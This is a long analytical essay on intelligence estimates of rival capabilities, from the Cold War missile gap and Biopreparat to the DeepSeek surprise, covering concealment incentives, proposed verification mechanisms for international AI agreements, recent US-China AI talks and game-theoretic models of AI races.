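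In August 1960, less than three weeks after the agencies agreed their new estimate, an American CORONA satellite returned the first film from orbit. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. The CORONA programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars over its life. Analysts learned what a launch site looked like from photographs of the Soviet test range, and could then search for similar sites elsewhere. By September 1961 the agencies had produced another estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

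| Launchers in | Joint estimate, February 1960 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The satellites improved the forecast as well as the count. A launch complex took at least a year and a half to build, so most of the launchers that could be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction already. The low end of the new forecast, 74 launchers, assumed 10 existing launchers and eight complexes of eight launchers each. The high end, 121, assumed 25 existing launchers and twelve complexes. The agencies declined to give a number for later dates, partly because they thought there was a good chance Soviet leaders had not yet decided.

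In about 1958 Soviet leaders secretly decided to build only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one. American analysts, unaware of this, saw that tests of the first missile were continuing and wrongly inferred that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers.

The Army's intelligence chief argued in 1960 that the failure to find any bases was evidence that there were few. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the country the cameras had covered. Suppose there were ten bases, each with the same independent chance of falling inside the photographed area. If the photographs covered a tenth of the likely places, the chance of missing all ten would be about 35%. If they covered half, it would be about 0.1%. By September 1961, after a few years of spending, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the likely areas, so finding no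 bases there had become informative.

The photographs came too late to prevent the alarm. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, another CIA publication, reports that the United States had by then started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The corrected count let the government plan its missile purchases more rationally in 1962 and 1963, and it exposed Khrushchev's bluff while he was threatening Berlin. The Air Force still disputed the count, claiming more than ten times the true number of launchers.

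### Biopreparat, 1973 to 1992

Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop vaccines and medicines for civilians while secretly working on weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, once its second-in-command, describes it in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) as a network of dozens of sites with roughly 30,000 staff.

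A factory can grow bacteria for a vaccine and for a weapon in the same kind of tank, and from above, a weapons plant inside a pharmaceutical complex looks like part of the complex. Western agencies suspected several Soviet sites, and in April 1979 they received a warning when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade.

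In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept up an offensive programme.

Thousands of people knew about Biopreparat, so Western agencies could in principle have learned of it. More satellites would have produced better pictures of buildings whose purpose was ambiguous. A larger recruiting effort might have worked sooner, but no agency could have chosen when a senior scientist would decide to leave. Burr quotes a congressman who defended the CIA after the 1949 Soviet atomic test by saying that nobody can order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Western governments got their best evidence on Biopreparat about 15 years after it began, largely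 because one scientist decided to leave.

Pasechnik revealed a secret about the present, which let Britain and the United States confront Soviet leaders with specific claims. Neither country could have learned from his information what the Soviet military planned to do with the weapons in a crisis.

### DeepSeek, 2024 and 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

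Outsiders could already have learned a good deal about DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023, covering its aim of building human-level AI and the size of its new office. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to about $34 million a year in subsidies for computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in autumn 2024. Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been buying thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021, and that an earlier DeepSeek model had started a price war among Chinese companies in mid-2024. In November 2024, the company released a preview of its reasoning model, with test scores.

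Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that campaigns for more spending on technology intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that he would "hazard a guess" that the intelligence agencies had not seen DeepSeek's breakthrough coming. He based this on how surprised policymakers seemed and had no access to the agencies' reports, so intelligence officers may have seen it coming.

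The officials had received a good estimate of the lead. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI briefed them before releasing its first reasoning model and said it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who handled OpenAI's relations with national security officials, said the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to catch up first. Officials and companies had wrongly assumed that the first to catch up would be American.

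#### The training cost

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's claim about cost. According to its technical report, the final training run for V3 used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted in the report that this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

Critics thought the full cost was far higher. Mok cites unnamed experts who told Reuters that the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion, and a source who told *Wired* that DeepSeek had probably used around 50,000 Nvidia chips. Mok himself says DeepSeek had 10,000 A100 chips worth about $80 million and 50,000 H800s worth $50 million. The $50 million figure can't be right, because it works out to $1,000 per H800, while the older A100 works out to $8,000. At the A100's price, the H800s would cost $400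 million.

Both sides can be correct, because they measure different things. Renting the chips for one successful training run can cost under $6 million even if the company owns hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and spent years on failed experiments. A spy with access to the company's accounts could have found out how much it had spent. But newspapers compared the cost of one run with American companies' spending on entire data centres, and correcting that mistake required no secret information.

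#### Was V3 on trend?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 fit an existing trend of falling costs. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability normally falls about fourfold a year. American developers had trained comparable models about a year earlier, and he judged V3 to be weaker than those models by enough to account for another twofold difference in cost. A training cost eight times lower would therefore have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the few tens of millions he gave for one of Anthropic's own models.

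Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reason to play down its achievement. His arithmetic also used American costs that were not public, so an outside analyst would have had to guess them. But he conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving. An analyst can use a trend in costs to predict roughly when someone will build a model of a given quality at a given price, but not who will do it.

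Testing would have helped with that. DeepSeek published the weights of its 2024 models, so any government could have run them and seen how quickly they were improving. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, raised the lack of independent testing with the House science committee in 2025. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, about eight months after R1. Doing the same a year earlier would have cost almost nothing compared with satellite reconnaissance.

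### Why agencies miss what they already have

In three of the four cases, someone had evidence for the right conclusion before the agencies changed their minds. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic explanation of why such evidence is missed in her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan's attack in 1941, American codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo asked for the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor, but Tokyo was also asking about other places, including Manila and the Panama Canal. Wohlstetter called the reports that pointed to the real attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". The two are easy to tell apart only after the event.

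The Cipher Brief concedes that its list of clues about DeepSeek is open to this objection. Suppose analysts follow 200 Chinese AI developers, one of which is about to match the American leaders. A clue such as admiring press coverage or a large new office appears for 90% of companies about to do so and 10% of all others. The clue would probably flag the right company, but it would also flag about 20 others, so each flagged company would have only about a 4% chance of being the right one. Collecting the same clue for 2,000 companies would add about 180 more false alarms. Among the original 200, a clue that was just as likely to flag the right company but appeared for only 1% of the others, such as a strong score on unpublished tests, would raise the chance to about 31%.

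Richard Betts, a political scientist, was more pessimistic in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He argued that the people who collect information seldom cause the worst failures. More often, leaders receive a warning but do not act on it, because the evidence is ambiguous and acting is expensive. Each remedy also has drawbacks. An agency that reports every worst case will raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. Colleagues soon ignore an official whose job is to argue against the majority. Reorganisations slow the agency down or fade once the scandal that prompted them is forgotten. Betts thought reforms could make failures somewhat rarer, and that governments should plan for those that still occurred.

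The missile gap partly supports his view. The photographs narrowed the disagreement, but the Air Force continued to dissent. The other agencies, however, changed their minds within about a year of the first film, which suggests that ambiguity was their main obstacle and that money could reduce it.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed the CIA's errors on Iran and Iraq, looked at how beliefs survive contrary evidence. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he describes analysts who thought in 1978 that the Shah of Iran would crack down if the protests against him became serious. They took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not serious, so only his fall could prove them wrong. In 2002, analysts treated the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons as a sign of good concealment, because Saddam Hussein had a history of hiding weapons.

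Evidence cannot change a belief when the analyst expects to see the same thing whether the belief is true or false. CIA analysts who were sure of their estimate of uranium reserves could treat the Bitterfeld calcium as a puzzle about the plant, not as a reason to doubt the estimate. An agency convinced that a rival has a secret AI project could likewise read the absence of any sign of one as proof that the project is well hidden.

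Jervis did not think better analysis would usually have produced the right answer. On Iraq, he thought it would have led to the same conclusion with less confidence. That gain is modest but often useful. If the CIA had taken the calcium seriously in 1947, it would probably not have predicted August 1949, but it might have told Truman that any date from 1949 to 1953 was possible.

### Failures that agencies could have repaired

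Calling such surprises inevitable can excuse too much, because many of the errors came from neglect and could have been corrected at modest cost. The office that forecast the Soviet bomb gave too little weight to the Bitterfeld reports it had. Nine months before the test, an official committee had already criticised the office for poor coordination of scientific intelligence. After the test, the CIA's own head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained that the forecast had rested entirely on geological reasoning. He blamed how analysts had used the information, not how it was collected. The government abolished the office in 1950.

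The Cipher Brief describes a similar obstacle in DeepSeek's case. American intelligence analysts have to clear bureaucratic hurdles before they can talk to people in the American technology industry, because the agencies treat such conversations as intelligence collection. The people who could best judge DeepSeek worked in that industry, and analysts could otherwise have phoned them. Changing the rule would cost very little, but the rule also protects Americans from spying by their own government.

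This reply is persuasive for the bomb and for DeepSeek, where the agencies already held the evidence or could have downloaded it. It is less persuasive for the missile gap, where analysts had almost no evidence on deployment until they got a new kind of camera, and for Biopreparat, where the deciding evidence was in the heads of people the agencies couldn't reach. It also benefits from hindsight. We now know that the calcium mattered, but the analysts of 1947 had to choose between two contradictory sets of figures, and the geological ones looked more scientific.

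Intelligence agencies also tend to correct for their last failure. After the Soviet atomic bomb, American agencies learned to take signs of rapid Soviet progress more seriously, and within a decade they were overestimating Soviet missiles. An office that learns from DeepSeek to watch small Chinese start-ups could miss a surprise from somewhere else.

### Launchers, fermenters and ideas

Intelligence spending worked best on missiles because a launcher is large, has only one use and takes more than a year to build. Satellites could count launchers, and counting those under construction gave a good forecast for two years ahead. Large data centres share some of these features, so an agency can expect watching them to be similarly useful. But a launcher is part of the weapon, while a data centre only loosely limits what a company could train.

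Biopreparat's laboratories were dual-use sites, where the same equipment could serve civilian and military purposes. A data centre is just as ambiguous from above, so more photographs add little once an agency knows the building exists. The agency then needs someone who has worked inside. A government can improve its chances of finding such a person by paying and protecting sources, but it can't control when it finds one.

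Ideas leave the fewest traces. Burr reports that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two on their bomb, and the analysts forecasting it did not know how much had leaked. In autumn 2024, an observer watching DeepSeek's offices, chips and power supply would have seen no change on the day its researchers worked out how to train a reasoning model. A source inside the company could have reported it, but only shortly before the company released its preview in November. Testing that preview immediately would have given Washington about two months' notice of R1.

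## Why do rivals hide capabilities, and what can inspection reveal?

Soviet leaders deliberately made American estimates less accurate. They hid Biopreparat's weapons work behind civilian medicine, and Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. If a government spends more on investigating a rival, the rival may therefore spend more on misleading it. Suppose an agency pays $30 million to check one suspicious site, and the rival pays $10 million to build a decoy that looks just as suspicious. The rival can then offset any increase in the agency's budget by spending a third as much. Satellites worked well against Soviet missile bases, probably because a convincing fake launch complex would have cost much more than another photograph.

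### Rivals that start with no secrets

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) examines whether rivals would create secrets even if they began with none. In its models, two states start with no private information, each decides how much to invest in its military, and then they bargain. If bargaining fails, they go to war, and the result depends on what both have built. Across a large class of such models, each state gains by keeping the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this uncertainty can lead to war.

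To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 100. Only A can arm, and it can do so secretly at a cost of 20. B then makes one final offer, which A accepts or rejects by going to war. War costs each side 10. An armed A would win 60 of the 100 on average, so fighting would leave it with 50 before subtracting the cost of arming. An unarmed A would win 30 on average and be left with 20.

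1. If B were certain that A had armed, it would offer 50, just enough to avoid war. A would then do better not to arm, because it would get the same 50 and save 20.
2. If B were certain that A had not armed, it would offer 20. A would then do better to arm in secret, refuse and fight, which would leave it with 30.
3. B can't be certain of either, so the only stable outcome is for A to be unpredictable. With these numbers, A arms 60% of the time. B makes the low offer two times in three, and war breaks out 40% of the time.

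If there is a 60% chance that A is armed, B does equally well on average with either offer. The high offer leaves it with 50. The low offer leaves it with 80 if A is unarmed and 30 if A is armed, which averages 50 at those odds. Governments don't set defence budgets at random, but the result is the same if A's choice depends on details that B can't see, such as a quarrel between ministers. Until A chooses, its choice is a mystery, because there is no decision yet for B to discover. After that, it is a secret.

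The example depends on A being able to arm in secret. If B could watch, A would arm every time, B would offer 50 and they would never fight. But A would still end up with 30 on average and B with 50, because the extra arms would use up what they saved by avoiding war, so neither side would have a reason to spend anything on openness.

Meirowitz and Sartori think their models explain why states spend so much on secrecy and why they often disagree about who is stronger. A government deciding whether to start a secret AI project faces a similar choice to the states in those models. If its rival is sure the project exists and makes concessions, the government could have had those concessions without paying for the project. If the rival is sure there is no project, starting one becomes more attractive. The comparison is weaker for companies, which have to show customers and investors what their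 AI models can do.

### When showing a capability destroys it

Some capabilities are worth hiding because they work better as a surprise. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that a state may conceal its strength to gain an advantage in battle even when it could prove that strength without effort or expense.

A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a way of breaking into the enemy's missile controls may stop working as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such capabilities clandestine. Secrecy keeps them useful in war but prevents them from deterring the enemy, which can't fear a weapon it doesn't know about. Announcing the weapon may not help, since the enemy can dismiss the claim as a bluff. Demonstrating it may persuade the enemy, but may also show it what to fix.

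The two political scientists propose judging a capability by whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could counter the capability after learning of it. By this test, a state should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter, and it can safely reveal one that is neither. The table applies the test to three Cold War cases and three features of AI.

| Capability | Are there other ways to do the job? | Could the rival respond easily? | Result |
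|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Soviet missile submarines, 1960s | No | Yes, with quieter submarines | The United States hid it |
| CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to jam Soviet command systems, early 1980s | No | Yes | The United States hid it |
| Intercepting Soviet air-defence radio, 1983 | Yes | No, a change of procedures would be slow and costly | The United States revealed it |
| A software flaw that an AI model has found | Perhaps not | Yes, with a patch | The test favours hiding it |
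| A new training method | Perhaps not | Yes, by copying it | The test favours hiding it |
| A very large stock of chips | Yes, others have chips too | No, matching it takes years | The test favours revealing it |

The submarine case shows how much a state can lose when a capability is disclosed. A spy ring led by John Walker, who worked in the US Navy, told the Soviets that the Americans could follow their submarines. Austin Long described the consequences in *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), a podcast from the journal International Security. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines that carried them close to home, where their own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained much of its ability to find the submarines. This time American admirals discussed that ability openly in Congress, because they thought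 the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about it. One former official told Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a challenge they could not overcome.

A country or company that leads in AI might advertise its data centres to persuade rivals to give up. Analysts should therefore treat such announcements as attempts to influence them, even when the figures are true.

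The test also means that analysts see a biased sample. A rival will tend to show capabilities it can risk losing, so any count based on what it shows will miss its most valuable and fragile ones. The bias is probably worse for a state project than for a company, because a company has to sell its models.

A rival can also reveal what a capability does but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real. According to one of the CIA officers behind the deception, it also fed them false technical information. As late as 1988, the CIA had seen no Soviet system for countering stealth. AI companies do something similar when they sell access to a model but keep its weights, training recipe and private reasoning secret. This secrecy protects them less well than it protected stealth, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly answered OpenAI's first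 reasoning models with one of its own.

Secrecy can leave a government unsure of its own strength too. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which most players had no clearance for the secret weapons and had to trust that they would work. One participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust". To estimate their country's lead in AI, officials have to compare the rival's hidden projects with domestic ones that they may not know about either.

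### What is easy to hide about AI, and what is hard

A trained model is a file. One with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A missile's owner has to build roads and launch pads that are visible from space, but copying a model takes hours and leaves nothing for a satellite to see. A training method may exist only in researchers' heads.

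A rival that fears attack has another reason to hide its capabilities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, lists concealment and deception among the ways to protect AI projects from sabotage.

The chips, power and staff behind a frontier model are much harder to hide. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government can track many of those chips from the factory. Thousands of people may work on a large project, and any of them could talk or leave. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state probably could not hide a project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task), because of the resources it would need.

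A less ambitious project might stay hidden. A site with 5,000 chips would need about 7.5 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts a chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100 in training, the site performs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In about five weeks, it could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, would take it 19 months. So a small site could produce a model that would have been close to the frontier in early 2026, but it could not quickly complete a run large enough to worry regulators.

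### What inspectors could check

A rival that agrees to be inspected usually does so because it wants to inspect the other side in return. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Scher and Thiergart were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. They assumed that governments would be strongly committed to an agreement and that a cheating state would have ample money and skill.

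A chip registry would record every advanced chip and its owner, from factory to data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and buildings are easy to disguise. The registry's accuracy would depend on its first count, which would have to include chips that smugglers have already moved. If a country's owners declared 950,000 of their 1 million chips, the undeclared 50,000 could fill ten hidden sites of 5,000 each.

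Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the registry with the actual machines. They could count chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This would show how many chips a site has, but not what they are computing.

Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay before each reply would limit how far away the chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. A reply within two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but a cheat who extracted the key could send the replies from another machine and make the chip appear to be somewhere it wasn't.

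To check what the chips do, inspectors could audit the site's records. The operator would log every job, and the inspectors would re-run a sample in a data centre that both sides trusted. If 2% of a long log were false, re-running 50 randomly chosen pieces would give a 64% chance of finding at least one false piece, and re-running 150 would give a 95% chance. The inspectors would also add up the chip-hours they could not account for. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so if inspectors could account for 97% of them, about 650,000 would remain unexplained. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which is too many for one such site to have hidden but few enough for five together.

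Hardware could make some violations physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising ideas is to let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Answering customers needs little outside communication, because 10,000 users reading ten words a second receive only about 0.6 megabytes a second. Training across many groups needs far more, because they have to exchange updates to the model's internal numbers. For a model with a trillion of these numbers, a full update is about a million megabytes, which would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second, and a training run needs thousands of updates. Researchers are finding ways to shrink the updates and send them less often, so the limit would have to leave a wide margin.

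Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor would compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the owner had declared, without passing the contents on. If anyone tampered with the processor, its casing would destroy it.

Inspectors might also want to test a rival's model, and they would need to know that it was the one the rival used. Some chips can already run code in a sealed area that neither side can look into. Both sides would approve a test program to run there, and the seal would let them confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

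Scher and Thiergart judged readiness in November 2024, and they expected most mechanisms to need years of research.

| Mechanism | What it would establish | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each declared chip | Possible with makers' records, weak on chips already smuggled |
| Data-centre visits and cameras | How many chips a site has, and that they stay there | Ready at once if a state admits inspectors |
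| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Re-running logged work | That the sampled jobs match the log | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow outside connections | That a group of chips can't usefully join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology, plus visits |
| Secure processor on each chip | That the chip does the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test, and would then fit existing chips |
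| Sealed model tests | That the tested model is the one in use | Simple versions soon, perhaps not safe against a determined state |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Anything that a witness knows | Usable now, with long precedent |

The verification mechanisms that were ready in 2024 depend on people entering buildings or talking to staff. Scher and Thiergart say such access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so they conclude that governments could verify many agreements even at short notice. More research money would leave fewer mechanisms unfinished, but it would not persuade a reluctant government to grant access.

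### What inspectors would miss

None of these checks would reveal a better algorithm. Inspectors could confirm that a site had run exactly the declared jobs and still learn nothing about an idea that a researcher had not yet tried. An interview might reveal it, but only if someone chose to talk.

New algorithms would also weaken the limits. Suppose two countries agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods then cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ when the ban began. The hidden site with 5,000 chips could finish that run in about nine weeks. The countries could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to know how fast the other side's methods were improving, and they couldn't learn that from the inspections.

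Small hidden sites are a problem even without new algorithms, because several can work together on one model. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would make inspections more expensive and intrusive.

Sealed tests of a declared model, like any capability test, would show only a minimum level of capability. A rival could also submit its second-best model unless inspectors had accounted for nearly all its chips. Inspection could not reveal plans that the rival's leaders had not yet made.

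### How inspection exposes other secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance with an agreement may see a lot more. Visitors to a data centre could learn its layout, its weak points and which military offices use it. Auditors who re-run a company's jobs could learn how it trains its models.

Political scientist Jane Vaynman and her coauthor Andrew Coe argued in 2020 that the tension between transparency and security is the core information problem for arms control. This tension can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if inspectors caught it. It will comply only if its chance of being caught is at least 20%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to each state, and that every ten percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 3. A 20% chance of detection then exposes secrets worth 6, so both states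 refuse. If every ten points exposed secrets worth only 1, each state would lose 2 and both would sign.

In their chapter of the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is hard to inspect without exposing too much else. They judge a technology by how easily an inspector can tell its military use from its civilian use, and by how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear power is comparatively easy to inspect because it has dedicated facilities, and access to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an AI model that plans deliveries can also plan military supply, and the same kind of system may serve a bank, a ministry and an air force. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell these uses apart, and close inspection would expose all of them. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they think an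 AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would fail.

Katzke and Futerman reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a state project to build superintelligence. They expect it to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. Both arguments can be right, because the first is about AI spread across thousands of products and the second is about a single huge project. An agreement that banned only the huge project would be much easier to check. But if better methods let a few small sites do the same work, inspectors would be back in the dead zone.

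Careful design can also reduce what inspection exposes. Location reports need to reveal only the region a chip is in, and inspectors can check that outside connections are slow by visiting, without access to code. Arms-control negotiators have designed inspections this way before. The Open Skies Treaty let member states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take pictures, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft beforehand, or provide its own, to make sure that it carried only the agreed sensors (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

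Bucknall and colleagues also think verification research is one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the Joint Verification Experiment, to test ways of checking limits on nuclear weapons. A joint project on AI would let each side examine equipment the other might have rigged, such as a shared data centre or a secure processor, before trusting it.

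### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. They point out that governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

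Leading states and companies would form what the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel" and set similar rules for AI. Members might have to put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and make the systems' reasoning open to audit. They would sell military AI only to countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for business reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

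A watermark identifies a marked system as military, but an unmarked system might be civilian or secretly military. Auditors would have to search unmarked systems to tell, which would bring back the exposure that the cartel was supposed to avoid. The rule about separate chips and networks is stronger, because cheating would mean running military work on civilian machines, where more people could notice it.

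Vaynman and Volpe admit that the cartel needs favourable conditions: any secret advantage from cheating must be small and short-lived, the rules must not expose important company secrets, and the first country to build human-level AI must not gain a decisive military advantage. These conditions may hold for drones and targeting software, but they are least likely to hold for the most advanced models, where governments most want reassurance. Even if the cartel worked perfectly, members would learn which of a rival's systems were military, but not how far ahead the rival's best model was.

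### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not set up any inspections.

The two governments tried again in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House expected it to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree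 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agreement also included a channel for reporting incidents.

In November Bessent said that the dialogue existed and that the two countries were setting up the channel for promptly warning each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Shared methods would help each side interpret the other's test results but would not give it access to the other's unreleased models. A government could also hide an incident by not reporting it.

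Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he did not expect this to affect competition between the two countries. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a more general Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

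VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Even a written agreement would be hard to check. Satellites cannot photograph an officer's approval of a strike, and an inspector seeking proof would need the command records that armed forces guard most closely.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Under a chip registry, China would declare its full stock, including any smuggled chips, to the US government, which is trying to keep those chips away from it. The commitments Bessent has described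 include no chip counts or visits to data centres.

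## Does knowing more about a rival make an AI race safer?

In some mathematical models of AI races, a catastrophe becomes more likely when a government learns more about its rival, because the rival reacts to what the government knows. With no rival reacting, a government can't expect to lose by learning more. Governments that ask for chip counts and inspections usually assume instead that both sides become safer once each can see what the other has.

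### Why free information helps a lone decision-maker

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another. He proved that if a long report contains everything in a short one, a decision-maker with the long report can expect to do at least as well, whatever their goals. This is true even if the short report is blank, so free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it.

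Suppose a government has a new AI model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for another year. It thinks the rival is equally likely to be a year behind or a week behind. If the rival is a year behind, testing is worth 10 to the government and releasing now is worth 4. If the rival is a week behind, testing is worth 0 and releasing now is worth 6. Either choice is worth 5 on average. If a free report revealed the rival's position, the government would test when the rival was a year behind and release when it was a week behind, which is worth 8 on average.

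Now suppose the rival learns that the government has the report. The rival expects the government to release early whenever the race is close, so in a close race it drops its own testing and hurries. Releasing early is then worth −4 to the government and testing is worth −6, because either way the rival's untested model may cause a disaster. The government expects (10 − 4)/2 = 3, less than the 5 it expected without the report. Throwing the report away would not restore the 5, because the rival couldn't tell. Blackwell's proof still holds for any fixed behaviour by the rival, but here the government is worse off because the rival changes its behaviour.

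### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies this kind of reasoning to a race to build the first very powerful AI, using a model with four quantities.

- Capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ for each team, with every value equally likely. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety, *s*, is a number between 0 and 1 that each team chooses.
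- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is *n*.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

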